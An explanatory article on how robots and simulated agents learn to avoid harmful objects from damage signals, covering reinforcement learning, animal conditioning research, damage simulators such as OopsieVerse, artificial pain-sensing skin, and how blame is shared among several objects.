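# How embodied agents learn from damage to avoid harmful objects

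## What damage signals and avoidance learning are

In avoidance learning, an animal or machine learns to keep away from something that has harmed it. Psychologists have studied this since the early twentieth century, mostly with mild electric shocks. Engineers began studying it later, when they started to build robots that could break themselves or the things around them, and simulated characters that could lose health. The two groups use different terms for much the same process, so a newcomer needs to know some of both.

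An embodied agent is a robot, an animal or a simulated character that senses and acts through a body that its surroundings can affect. Definitions vary in strictness. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) includes any AI system with a visual, virtual or physical form. *Physical AI* (2026) requires a physical agent to use feedback from the physical effects of its actions to adjust its later actions. Learning from damage depends on this kind of feedback, which an on-screen avatar that nothing can hurt does not receive.

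### A robot and a hot plate

Suppose a household robot starts work in a kitchen with a health of 100. It finds five unfamiliar objects, A to E, on the worktop. Handling an object brings a benefit of 5, and walking past it brings 0. Object C is a hot plate, and touching it has a net outcome of −30. These figures are invented for illustration.

The −30 includes the usual benefit of 5, so the burn itself counts for −35. If a point of lost health counts as a point of penalty, the first touch takes the robot from 100 to 65, the second takes it to 30, and a third would destroy it. The robot cannot see heat, so before the first touch it has no reason to treat C differently from the other objects on the worktop, and it must learn to avoid C before the third.

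### Health, damage signals and reflexes

Health is a number that starts at a maximum and falls as damage accumulates. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for robot simulators that gives the robot and each object in the scene a health value from 100 down to 0. Both a burned robot arm and a dropped wine bottle lose health.

A damage signal is any internal reading an agent can use to tell that its body, or an object in its care, has been harmed or is about to be. In the kitchen, it might be a gripper temperature reading that rises past its safe limit. The signal may not match the actual damage. *Evolving Afferent Architectures* (Maass, Janzen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a body whose true state of wear is hidden from the part of the agent that chooses actions. That part has to rely on physical readings, such as stress and strain, and on warning signals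 computed from them. The warning signals are combined into a single level between 0 and 1 that estimates how risky the present situation is.

A damage signal also does not imply that the agent feels pain. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026), a study of a robot arm covered in touch-sensitive skin, uses the term "artificial nociception" for detecting and encoding potentially damaging stimulation, and distinguishes it from subjective pain.

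An agent can detect damage without learning to avoid its cause. Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017), in *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, observed that roboticists had mostly used damage signals to trigger preprogrammed movements. Such a reflex pulls the gripper off a hot plate, but it leaves the robot just as likely to reach for the plate the next day. Remembering damage can matter more than sensing it. In simulations of floor-layers' knees by Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, sensing wear added only one year to a working life when the worker forgot it overnight, and 4.4 years when the worker remembered it.

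### Reward, value and surprise

Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts behaviour by trial and error to increase the expected sum of future rewards. The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A reward is a number the agent receives after each step, such as the 5 for handling object A. A penalty is a negative reward, such as the −30 for touching object C. Someone has to decide how to convert the damage signal, which is a sensor reading, into a penalty. Maass and colleagues, for instance, apply one penalty for harm that the warning level predicts and another for damage that has already occurred.

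An agent's policy is what it does in each situation. For example, an agent in a kitchen might pick up whatever is on the worktop, which is a bad policy if some of the objects can damage it.

Value is the total reward that an agent can expect from a given point onwards. *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) distinguishes reward, which marks what is good immediately, from value, which marks what is good in the long run. When the robot's open gripper hovers over C, nothing bad has happened and the reward so far is 0. But if the policy is to close the gripper, the value of that moment is −30. An agent that learns values can therefore turn back before the harm occurs, even when the reward so far gives it no reason to.

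The prediction error is the gap between what happened and what the agent expected:

$$\delta = \text{outcome} - \text{expectation}$$

Suppose the robot gained 5 each time it handled A and B, and expects 5 from C as well. Its first touch of C then gives δ = −30 − 5 = −35. If it comes to expect −30 and touches C again, δ is 0 because it predicted the burn, even though the burn is just as bad. When the touch is one step in a longer task, the outcome consists of the reward just received and the predicted value of the agent's next situation. *Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes* (2022) describes the resulting error as a measure of the agent's surprise.

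Researchers first used the prediction error to explain learning about rewards and later applied it to pain. According to the review *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025), it is the central teaching signal in models of pain learning. The error is negative when an outcome is worse than expected and positive when expected pain does not occur. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* gives the example of a patient who has learned not to bend a knee after surgery and finds, some weeks later, that bending it no longer hurts. In the kitchen, a robot that expects −30 from C but finds the plate cold gets an outcome of 5 and an error of +35.

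### Conditioning, punishment, avoidance and escape

Psychologists classify learning about harm by what the harm depends on. In classical conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov demonstrated with dogs and food, a cue precedes an event regardless of what the animal does. If a tone regularly precedes a shock, a rat learns to freeze when it hears the tone. In punishment, the harm depends on the animal's own action. If pressing a lever produces a shock, the rat presses it less. In active avoidance, an action prevents the shock, so the animal performs that action more.

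Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, lay these cases out using two probabilities, that of harm given the action and that of harm without it:

- P(harm | action) > P(harm | no action): the arrangement punishes the action.
- P(harm | action) < P(harm | no action): the arrangement strengthens the action, because the action keeps harm away.
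- The two are equal: the animal's behaviour makes no difference, and it is likely to learn only about cues.

Touching C is a case of punishment because the probability of damage is 1 if the agent touches it and 0 if it doesn't. Negative rewards in RL also correspond to punishment, since they weaken the actions that lead to them. They are often confused with "negative reinforcement", which in psychology means strengthening an action because it stops or prevents something bad.

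Avoidance, in the broad sense, is behaviour that prevents a bad outcome. It can be active, like jumping a barrier before a shock arrives, or passive, which in the laboratory usually means staying put, according to the glossary in *The amygdala*. A robot that leaves a hot plate alone is showing passive avoidance. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues would class the learning behind it as punishment, because one specific act brings the harm and almost anything else the robot might do is safe.

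Escape ends a bad outcome after it has begun, while avoidance prevents it. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* describes an early experiment by Vladimir Bechterev in which escape turned into avoidance. A person rested a hand on two electrodes, one under the palm and one under a finger, and a bell rang two seconds before a mild shock. Lifting the finger broke the circuit. At first, people lifted the finger when the shock came, which is escape. Within a few trials, they were lifting it at the bell and avoiding the shock.

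The person made the same movement both times, but making it before the harm required a warning. A robot that pulls its gripper off the plate after being burned has escaped, but it has already lost some health. To avoid the burn, it has to recognise a warning beforehand, and what it should treat as a warning is less obvious than it seems.

### Three lessons from one burn

When the robot burned itself, it was grasping object C at, say, the left end of the worktop. It could learn to avoid the object, the action, or the place. If nobody rearranges the kitchen, a robot that avoids C and a robot that avoids the left end behave identically, so both appear well trained.

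Suppose somebody swaps C with A overnight. The robot visits all five objects again and handles each one that its lesson does not rule out.

| Lesson drawn from the burn | Behaviour on the next round | Total outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Handles all five, burns itself again | −10 |
| Avoid the object C | Handles A, B, D and E | 20 |
| Avoid the action of grasping | Handles nothing | 0 |
| Avoid the left end of the worktop | Leaves A alone, handles B, D, E and C | −15 |

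The robot with the place lesson does worse than one that learned nothing, because it gives up a safe object and burns itself anyway. The action lesson prevents burns but makes the robot useless. The object lesson works best only because the object caused the burn. If the heat had come from a hot spot in the worktop, the place lesson would have been right, and the robot that avoided C would have burned itself on A.

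Psychologists have long distinguished such lessons by changing one part of a task and watching what the animal does. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes the history of a cross-shaped maze in which rats learned to find food. The maze used a reward, but the same logic applies to harm. A rat that always starts from the north arm and finds food in the west arm could be learning "go west" or "turn right". The experimenter then starts it from the south arm. The rat has learned the action if it turns right again, and the place if it turns left, towards the west arm. Edward Tolman, who designed the first of these tasks, found that rats learned places faster and took place learning to be more basic. Later experiments did not always find this, and the settled view is that either kind of learning can dominate, depending on the amount of training, what the animal can see, and how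 aroused it is.

Many seemingly simple experiments on harm have ambiguous results. A rat that stops pressing a lever after shocks may have learned that pressing is bad, or it may be afraid of the lever and its location. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues recommend giving the rat a second, unpunished action. A rat that gives up both actions is probably afraid of its surroundings, while one that gives up only the punished action has learned about that action. In the neatest version, the rat can push the same bar left or right and only left pushes are punished, so location cannot explain any difference. Fear contributes most in early sessions, and suppression specific to the punished action grows with training.

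Fruit flies show a similar order. Mendoza, Colomb and colleagues (2014), in *Drosophila FoxP Mutants Are Deficient in Operant Self-Learning*, fixed flies in place and switched on a heat beam whenever a fly tried to turn to one side. After eight minutes of training with no other cue, normal flies spent about 82% of a heat-free test attempting the safe turn. In another version, the colour of the light changed along with the heat, so colour and turn predicted the heat equally well. After eight minutes of this training, the flies had learned the colour but not the turn. After sixteen minutes, they favoured the safe turn even when the colours were removed. A mutation that impaired learning about turns left learning about colours intact, which suggests that the two kinds of learning use partly separate mechanisms. Ehweiner, Duch and colleagues (2024), in *Wings of Change*, traced learning about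 turns to a protein in the nerve cells that steer the wings.

People can also recognize what is hurting them without learning which of their actions brings it on. In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2025), 267 adults played an online game in which clicking on either of two planets could earn points. After a while, clicks on one planet sometimes also drew a pirate ship that took points away, while clicks on the other drew a harmless ship. Players generally came to dislike the pirate ship quickly, but only 70 worked out from experience which planet attracted it and stopped clicking there. Another 126 stopped once the experimenters told them which planet it was, and 71 largely carried on even then.

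In all three cases, learning about an outside cue was easier than learning about one's own action. This helps the kitchen robot, whose problem is an outside object, but it would hinder a robot that keeps cracking eggs because it grips too hard.

### What the builder has to settle

Whoever builds the robot has five questions to answer, and they come in this order because each answer feeds the next.

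1. How much harm was there? The −30 came free with the example. A real robot has only sensor readings, and something must turn them into a number.
2. What caused it? C is a suspect, but so are the grasp, the worktop, and anything the robot touched a minute earlier.
3. How strongly should behaviour change? The learning rate is the fraction of the prediction error that one experience corrects. At a rate of 1, a single burn moves the expectation for C from 5 to −30, which is single-trial learning. At a rate of 0.1 it moves only to 1.5, and since walking past is worth 0, the robot will reach for the hot plate again.
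4. What else should the robot avoid? Another plate of the same shape may well be hot too. A blue bowl that merely shares C's colour probably isn't.
5. When should it reconsider? Plates cool down. But a robot that always walks past C never touches the cold plate, and so never gets the error of +35 that would correct it.

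## Measuring damage so that an agent can learn from it

In the kitchen example, the burn from object C took away 35 points, but a real gripper only provides a reading such as 75 degrees. Its builder has to decide how many points to deduct for that reading and how the learning algorithm should use them. These decisions limit what the robot can learn, because it can't learn to avoid a harm that its damage signal leaves out.

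### What to count and where to send it

A robot that measures only damage to itself has no reason to handle an egg gently. If it also measures damage to objects, it needs to know which objects matter and when, since it should avoid cracking an egg when putting it in the fridge but may have to crack it when cooking.

The builder can also track one health number for the whole body or one for each part. A single number is easy to turn into a penalty, but it doesn't distinguish a scorched finger from a bent elbow, which call for different changes in behaviour. With separate numbers, the builder needs a rule for combining them. If one of a robot's twenty parts is destroyed and the other parts are unharmed, the average health falls only from 100 to 95, while the minimum falls to 0.

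Damage signals also differ in timing. A measure of current harm helps the robot work out what caused it, while a running total shows how much more the body can take. Both describe damage that has already happened. A prediction can come before the damage, but it can be wrong. For example, a robot that is penalized for every warm surface will avoid many harmless ones.

Finally, the signal has to reach the learning algorithm somehow. The OopsieVerse software by Balaji and colleagues allows four routes:

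- **Observation.** The robot sees its own health, so it can act more cautiously at 30 than at 100. Seeing the number doesn't by itself give it a reason to keep the number high.
- **Penalty.** Every lost point reduces the reward. The robot will still accept damage when the benefit is larger. If handling C brought 50 instead of 5, each touch would net 15 and the robot might keep going until the third one destroyed it.
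- **End of the episode.** An episode is one run of a task. If it ends when health reaches zero, the robot loses whatever it could still have earned, but lesser damage costs nothing.
- **Budget.** The robot maximises its reward while keeping expected damage below a limit. Because the limit applies to the average, a 1-in-100 chance of total destruction uses up only one point of it.

### How DamageSim turns forces into lost health

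DamageSim is the part of OopsieVerse that calculates damage. At every time step, it reads data on forces, temperatures and liquids from an existing robot simulator and converts them into lost health. It treats the robot and each object as a set of rigid parts called links, such as the door and the casing of a microwave. Each link has its own health, and an object's health is the lowest health among its links.

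For mechanical damage, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Collect all the contact forces on a link, along with the link's acceleration.
2. Split each force into a component along the direction of acceleration and a component at right angles to it. The first mostly reflects knocks and drops, which change how the link is moving. The other mostly reflects squeezing and pressing against something fixed.
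3. Add up the sizes of the components across all contacts, to get $F_\parallel$ and $F_\perp$. Adding sizes matters because the forces from two fingers squeezing an egg cancel out, and the egg stays still, but both fingers can crush it.
4. Combine the two totals into a single load, using weights α and β that depend on the object: $\text{load} = \alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp$.
5. Compare the load with the object's threshold: $\text{damage} = \text{scale} \times \max(\text{load} - \text{threshold},\ 0)$.
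6. Subtract the damage from the link's health.

Suppose the kitchen robot knocks a mug against the tap, with a force of 40 along the acceleration and 20 across it. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the load is 40 + 10 = 50. If the mug has a threshold of 30 and a scale of 0.5, the damage is 0.5 × (50 − 30) = 10, and the mug's health falls from 100 to 90. If both forces were half as large, the load would be 25, which is below the threshold, and the mug would take no damage.

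The calculation repeats at every step, so ten steps at the same load would destroy the mug. The formula doesn't account for how long a step lasts, so halving the simulator's time step without also halving the scale would double the damage from a steady squeeze.

Balaji and colleagues chose much harsher settings for some objects than for the mug. Their wineglass has a threshold of 15 and a scale of 100, so a load of 16 takes it from 100 to 0. Under the forces that chipped the mug, the wineglass would lose 3,500 points, while their box of crackers would lose none. This is reasonable for glass, which tends to be either intact or broken, but it gives the robot almost no partial damage to learn from.

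Thermal damage works the same way, except that there are two thresholds. An object loses health in proportion to how far its temperature rises above its upper limit or falls below its lower one. The robot's upper limit is 40 degrees, and at each step it loses one point for every degree above that. A burn of 35 points could therefore mean one step at 75 degrees or seven steps at 45. The simulator, OmniGibson, stores only one temperature per object, so a burned fingertip counts as a burn to the whole robot.

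For fluid damage, DamageSim counts the simulated liquid particles touching a link. A laptop takes no damage from the first 20 particles and loses 5 health points per step for each additional one, so 30 particles would halve its health in one step. RoboCasa, the other simulator the researchers adapted, supports only mechanical damage.

Users have to set these parameters by hand. The researchers describe the results as approximations and didn't check them against measurements of real breakage. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing two ways of carrying a wineglass than for predicting whether a particular wineglass would survive. They also record only what was harmed, so when the robot's health falls by 35, the health score doesn't show that the hot plate caused it.

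### Training robots with a damage score

To test whether the score was useful, Balaji and colleagues built OopsieBench, a set of 32 simulated household tasks. Most can be done either quickly, at the risk of breaking something, or more carefully, without that risk.

The researchers began with imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy human demonstrations. Operators steered a simulated robot through five tasks and could see live health bars for the objects in half of the demonstrations. The researchers then trained policies on different selections of this data and ran each policy 30 times per task. A run counted as safe if the robot finished the task with every object's health above 95.

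The policy trained on all the demonstrations finished the countertop-wiping task every time, but safely only 35% of the time. Across the five tasks, policies were substantially safer when they learned only from operators who had seen the health bars. Deleting every demonstration in which something's health fell below 95 also improved safety, as did deleting only the moments just before damage. Completion rates fell slightly. The amount of data used is unclear because the paper gives 90 demonstrations in one place and 450 in another, while its appendix lists 360.

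A policy trained this way never experiences damage. It copies people after the researchers have removed their accidents. The RL experiments are closer to the kitchen robot's situation, because there the agent caused damage itself and paid for it:

$$\text{reward} = \text{task reward} - w \times \text{damage}$$

In one task, the robot had to put down a plate it was already holding on a counter. With the task reward alone, it learned to drop the plate, because that was the quickest way to get it closer to the target, and almost none of its runs were safe. Adding the damage penalty raised the share of safe runs to more than 80%. The policy could observe only the positions of the gripper and the plate, so the improvement came from the penalty and not from observing a health bar.

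The penalty also improved policies that had already been trained on a task. One policy, trained on 50 demonstrations of moving a cup of water, half of them unsafe, finished safely 20% of the time. After 30,000 more steps of practice with the penalty, it finished safely every time. A policy for shelving a cereal box improved less, from 13% to 33%. The researchers left that policy unchanged and trained a second one to choose the random noise from which the first generates movements. This may explain the smaller gain, since the robot could only select among movements it could already make.

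They also tested GR00T N1, a general-purpose robot model that NVIDIA published in March 2025, without training it further on these tasks.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Pick up a scrubber | 28% | 8% |
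| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Attach a camera | 8% | 4% |

Moving an item into the microwave was the only task in which all of GR00T's successful runs were free of damage. Average health in that task was still only 29 out of 100, so the failed runs must have done a lot of damage. Any damage disqualified a run from counting as a clean success, which is a stricter rule than in the imitation experiments. Some of the gap between successes and clean successes may also come from the hand-set thresholds, since a robot that loses health above 40 degrees will struggle to light a fire unharmed. The paper reports 30 runs per task, but every percentage is a multiple of 4, which fits 25 runs better.

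The last experiment tested two of the imitation policies on a real robot arm. Each policy made 10 attempts at shelving a cereal box and 10 at pouring water near a laptop. The policy trained on filtered demonstrations completed 13 attempts safely and behaved unsafely in 3, compared with 1 and 15 for the policy trained on demonstrations without health bars. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, although two tasks are a narrow test. The researchers judged the damage by eye because real objects have no health bars, and the arm did not learn from its own spills.

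### Warnings that come before the damage

DamageSim's health falls only once harm has occurred. Maass and colleagues designed a signal that is supposed to rise beforehand. They simulated a bricklayer's knee over decades of work and gave it 64 artificial nerve endings, or afferents. Each afferent computes a weighted sum *u* of physical readings such as stress and strain, then updates its activation *a*:

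$$a(t) = (1-\beta)\,a(t-1) + \beta\,\sigma\big(\alpha\,(u(t)-\theta)\big)$$

Here θ is the afferent's threshold, and σ squashes the result to between 0 and 1. The gain α sets how sharply the afferent switches on, and β sets how quickly it reacts. (These are different from the weights α and β in DamageSim.)

Suppose β is 0.2 and a heavy load pushes σ close to 1. The activation rises to 0.2 after one step, 0.36 after two and 0.67 after five. Once the load is gone and σ is close to 0, the activation falls by about a fifth at each step. A brief knock causes only a small rise, while sustained pressure builds up to a strong warning. Health in DamageSim never recovers in this way. A weighted average of all 64 activations gives the overall warning level, which the researchers call a computational afferent trace.

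They used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the afferents' settings. For each candidate, they trained a policy by RL, then scored it on its task performance and the damage it caused. The algorithm therefore favoured settings that produced warnings a policy could learn from.

Another warning rises when the knee's readings differ too much from those predicted by a model of a healthy knee. A kitchen robot could react the same way to a mug that is heating up faster than predicted, even while the mug is still cool enough to hold.

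The reward has four parts:

$$r = \text{task} - \lambda_1\,\text{warning} - \lambda_2\,\text{new damage} - \lambda_3\,\text{remembered risk}$$

The agent calculates the remembered risk from an episodic memory of earlier harmful or alarming moments. It looks up the five moments most similar to the current one and averages the damage that followed them, giving closer matches more weight.

In the kitchen, suppose λ₁ is 10 and the warning level reaches 0.6 as the gripper approaches C. The robot then receives a penalty of 6, which is more than the 5 it could gain, so it has a reason to turn back before contact. If it touches the plate anyway, the warning, the damage and the memory can all add penalties for the same burn. Maass and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour is sensitive to the reward design, and they haven't yet tested this systematically.

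The researchers removed components one at a time to see which mattered. The full system had an average task score of 0.166. The score fell to −0.024 when the policy received direct damage feedback instead of the warnings, and to 0.012 when the researchers designed the afferents by hand. Without the mismatch signal, the knee accumulated 4.01 units of damage in an extended test, compared with −0.045 for the full system.

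That negative figure can't be right as it stands, because the paper defines damage as never falling below zero. It also undermines the claim that damage was about 90 times higher without the mismatch signal. The paper calls this signal essential in the ablation section but optional in an appendix.

The researchers concede that episodic memory doesn't consistently help. Without it, the system raised many false alarms, and its average warning level was about 0.5, compared with about 0.17 for the full system. But its task score without memory was 0.488 at age 60, well above the full system's average.

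The paper also leaves unclear how much the simulated bricklayer slowed down with age. In the main results, average work intensity fell 18%, from 0.642 at age 20 to 0.528 at age 80. The conclusion reports this reduction as 23%, but the abstract gives 23% as the reduction in high-risk actions, a different quantity. An appendix on policies trained for ten times as long reports actions near 0.99 at every age, while the warning level rose from 0.13 to 0.95.

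The experiments give some support to the idea that early warnings are easier to learn from than damage itself. Their main limitation for a robot facing five objects is that the agent decided only how hard to work, so it could learn to do less but not to leave C alone while still handling A.

### Robot skin that detects injury

Simulators can report the force on every link, but a physical robot needs sensors. The simplest approach is to set a threshold on one reading. *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* describes a robot arm whose sensor converts a temperature difference into a voltage. If the voltage is high enough, a motor makes a preset movement. *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* presents a prosthetic sensor with separate channels for touch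 and pain. The pain signal begins at a pressure of 12.80 kilopascals.

A threshold is based on how strong a stimulus is, which doesn't always match how much harm it does. A firm handshake can press harder than a knife while doing less harm. Some newer skins therefore detect injury separately. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) describes a skin that triggers a reflex under intense or lasting pressure, without waiting for the central processor. The skin also locates injured areas so that someone can replace the damaged module.

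Fukagawa and Matsumoto (2026), in *Bio-Inspired Internal Representations of Tactile Sensation, Pain, and Damage for Artificial Skin*, tried to separate pain from damage in software. Their artificial skin is a grid of copper wires under a silicone sheet, with 36 crossing points that respond to touch. They recorded 300 examples of ordinary touching and trained a neural network to reconstruct and predict them. They count a momentary departure from the normal pattern as pain and a lasting one as damage. After a painful touch, the pain threshold drops quickly and takes much longer to recover, as it does in living skin.

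The researchers then cut and scraped the skin with a knife. Their method was modestly better than a simple threshold at telling damaged skin from intact skin, scoring 0.653 to the threshold's 0.511 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It raised no false alarms in a test with gentle touches, but when the researchers pressed hard on undamaged skin, it reported damage in 72 of 340 frames, despite the abstract's claim of zero false positives under strong contact. It found longer cuts sooner, though it missed some medium-length ones, and its detection times for scrapes followed no clear pattern.

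Other sensors detect injury through its effect on the body. According to the review *Toward Autonomous Self‐Healing in Soft Robotics*, some soft robots contain conductive paths that break when something cuts the skin, and the pattern of broken paths shows where the cut is. A leak changes how an inflatable actuator moves, so Deshpande, Cheng and Hester (2026), in *Real-time Puncture Detection and Recovery for Pneumatic Soft Actuators*, detect punctures with a single motion sensor and use a separate model to estimate their severity.

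The arm with the heat sensor and the Hong Kong skin use their readings to trigger reflexes, while the puncture detector helps an actuator maintain its force after a leak. To learn avoidance from the same readings, a robot would also have to store each one with a record of what it was touching at the time.

### Harm that sends no signal

Some harms destroy the robot before it can record the damage. Suppose object E is a frayed cable that burns out the robot's controller on contact. The last log entry shows the gripper approaching E, with a reward of 0. The robot records no loss of health and no prediction error, and it could not learn from them without a working controller.

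This is harder to spot when the harm is occasional. For example, touching E might destroy a robot one time in ten and bring the usual benefit of 5 the other nine times. If the builder trains new robots on the logs of those that survived, E appears to be worth 5, just like A. If a destroyed robot counts as −100, the true average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−100) = −5.5.

Logs from destroyed robots help only if someone labels them correctly. Suppose a robot was expected to earn another 15 points when its log stopped. If the training software treats this as the end of the episode, it records a loss of 15 points, and future robots can learn from that. If the software treats it as a lost connection, it may fill in the missing 15 points and record no loss. Even with the correct label, destruction scores better than carrying on if the robot was expected to lose more points than it gained from the remaining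 work.

A simulator can easily record a robot's destruction because it keeps running afterward. In the water-moving task, Balaji and colleagues ended the episode with a large penalty as soon as the health of the robot, or of any object they were tracking, reached zero. A real robot would need something outside its body to do this, such as a base station that records the robot as destroyed when it stops responding. Similarly, when damage breaks a conductive path in a soft robot's skin, the loss of signal reveals the injury.

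An agent can also miss damage that isn't fatal. Fukagawa and Matsumoto's skin signals new damage only if it has also registered pain, so a cut that never registered as pain would not set off the alarm. They added this rule to prevent false alarms, but in one test on cut skin it delayed the alarm, because the damage score crossed its threshold before the pain score did.

Early warnings can help if the robot can sense the danger before contact, as with a hot plate that warms the air around it. A frayed cable may give no sign that the robot can sense. In that case, the robot has to know about the cable before first touching it, either because its builder programmed it to stay away or because it learned from the destruction of another robot.

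## Finding out which of several objects did the harm

A damage score measures how much health the kitchen robot lost, but it may not identify which object caused the loss. Suppose the robot sweeps its forearm across objects A, B and C at the same time, and its health falls from 100 to 65. C, the hot plate, caused the damage, but the robot can't tell that from a single reading. If it avoids all three objects from then on, it gives up 5 points each for A and B on every round. If it attributes the damage only to A or B, it will burn itself on C again.

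### Working out what touched what

If the robot records what it was touching when its health fell, it can rule out D and E, which could not have burned it from the far end of the worktop. Separate heat sensors along the arm would narrow down the possible causes further, because the sensor next to the plate would be the hottest.

Rats also use contact to narrow down the source of a shock. In an experiment that John Pinel and Dallas Treit published in 1978, each rat explored a box with bedding on the floor and two similar wire-wrapped prods on opposite walls. One prod gave it a single shock. *The Use of Conditioned Defensive Burying to Test the Effects of Pimozide* (Beninger, MacLennan and Pinel, 1980) reports that every rat then buried the prod that had shocked it. Researchers call this defensive burying.

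Treit's 1978 thesis, *Burying as a defensive response in rats*, reports that rats faced with two identical prods buried the one that had shocked them, and that they still buried a prod 20 days after it had shocked them. They did not bury a prod when the shock had come through a grid. Changing the prod's position or brightness before the test disrupted the burying, so the rats identified the harmful object partly by its location.

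Beninger and colleagues tested whether shocks make rats bury whatever is around. They shocked half their rats with a prod on the wall and the other half with a different prod, held by the experimenter at the opposite end of the box. A day later, the first group buried the wall prod much more than the second group did. The second group buried it a little, possibly because the two prods were similar.

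Stronger shocks can make animals less likely to distinguish the object that hurt them from others. In *Rats exposed to traumatic stress bury unfamiliar objects*, researchers shocked rats in the presence of a large object and put it in their home cages 28 days later. Rats that had received the strongest shocks spent 40% of the test burying it. But shocked rats also buried unfamiliar objects, so their burying reflected general wariness more than knowledge of what had hurt them.

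A robot without touch sensors has to judge contact from its cameras, which is difficult. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) tested three vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Each model saw three moments from a simulated episode in which a robot shared a home with a person, and had to decide whether the robot was safe, hitting its surroundings or hitting the person. The correct answers came from the simulator.

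The researchers scored the models out of 100, penalizing both missed collisions and false alarms. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 56.2, compared with 74.1 for a human expert with the same camera views. On average, the models detected 39% of collisions with the person but only 21.5% of collisions with the surroundings, which is worse than guessing among three answers. In some cases, the model detected no contact even when a wall filled the view from the gripper's camera.

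In a second task, the models had to give a warning before the collision. When the robot was about to hit furniture or a wall, 50.8% of the models' errors were warnings about the person instead. A robot that learned from such judgements could become wary of people while still bumping into tables.

Some of the difficulty comes from the cameras. With only the views from the robot's arm and the person's head, the human expert was no better than the models at recognizing collisions with the surroundings, because neither camera showed the robot's whole body. The models also had no touch or joint readings, and newer models may do better. However, the benchmark tests only whether models can tell if the robot hit a person or something else, while the kitchen robot has to identify which of several neighbouring objects it touched and with which part of its body.

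### Sharing the blame between two objects

Even a perfect record of contacts leaves A, B and C on the list. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how animals learn when several cues come before the same event. For each cue present, the rule changes the prediction V as follows:

$$\Delta V = \text{rate} \times \left(\text{outcome} - \sum V\right)$$

The agent adds up the harm predicted by every cue present. *How common is a common error term?* explains that all of these cues therefore share a single prediction error. If one object already accounts for the harm, the agent has less error left to learn from about the others.

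In the kitchen, let V be the predicted burn from an object, with 1 standing for the full 35 points. The robot touches B and C together, each with a rate of 0.3 and a starting V of 0:

| Joint burn | Sum of V before | Error | Change in each V | New V for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Third | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

Each value is approaching 0.5. If C had burned the robot with no other object present, C's value would have approached 1. This weakening of one cue by another is called overshadowing.

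An even split is correct if B and C each contribute half the harm. If C did all of it, the split makes B look dangerous and C look half as bad as it is. That may still be good enough, because after the first burn the robot expects 5 − 0.3 × 35 = −5.5 from touching either object alone, so it avoids both. This keeps the robot safe, but it avoids B unnecessarily.

Overshadowing is more dangerous when one object is more noticeable than the other. The rule represents this difference by giving each object its own rate. Suppose B is a bright red bowl with a rate of 0.45 and C is a dark plate with a rate of 0.05. After one joint burn, the robot's health falls from 100 to 65, but C's value is only 0.05. The robot expects to lose less than 2 points by touching C, so it reaches for it and burns itself again. Its health falls to 30, and C's value rises to just under 0.10. The robot now expects to lose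 3.4 points and gain 5, so it reaches for C again, and the third burn destroys it.

Leon Kamin measured overshadowing in rats that were pressing a bar for food. A three-minute signal ended with a brief shock. Kamin divided the presses during the signal by the total presses during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing. Kamin (1967) reported in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* that rats that had received eight shocks after a light and a faint noise together had a ratio of 0.03 for the light alone and 0.42 for the noise alone. When the shocks were four times as strong, rats feared both the light and the noise.

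### When a known danger hides a new one

Suppose the robot has already learned that C burns, so C's value is 1. It then touches C and D together and loses 35 points. The error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so D's value stays at 0 however often this happens, an effect psychologists call blocking.

Kamin demonstrated it by comparing several groups of rats, including these three:

| Training with shock | Ratio for the light alone |
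|---|---|
| Noise 16 times, then noise and light together 8 times | 0.45 |
| Noise and light together 8 times | 0.05 |
| Noise 24 times | 0.44 |

The first group had received eight shocks after the light, but feared it no more than rats that had never experienced the light and shock together. They had noticed the light, because the median ratio across 153 rats rose from 0.02 to 0.15 when it was first added to the noise, before any shock could follow. Kamin proposed that an animal learns about a signal only if the shock that follows is surprising. In support of this, rats learned to fear the light when the shock became four times stronger at the moment the light was added (0.14), but mostly did not when the shock had been that strong from the start (0.36).

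Blocking gives the right answer if D is harmless and merely happened to be next to the plate. It misleads in two cases:

- **D is hot too.** Two plates at 75 degrees don't heat the arm to 150, so the burn may be no worse than C alone would cause, and nothing surprises the robot.
- **The first lesson was wrong.** If the robot had put all the blame on B, a later burn from B and C together would teach it nothing about C. The early mistake would protect itself.

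The rule can also go wrong when the robot has already learned that both objects are harmful. If C and D each have a value of 1, which predicts a loss of 35, the robot predicts a loss of 70 from touching them together. When it loses only 35, the error is −1, and at a rate of 0.3 both values fall to 0.7, so the robot becomes less cautious after burning itself. Rescorla found a similar drop in animals, known as overexpectation. It happens because the rule adds the predictions for each object, which suits forces better than temperatures.

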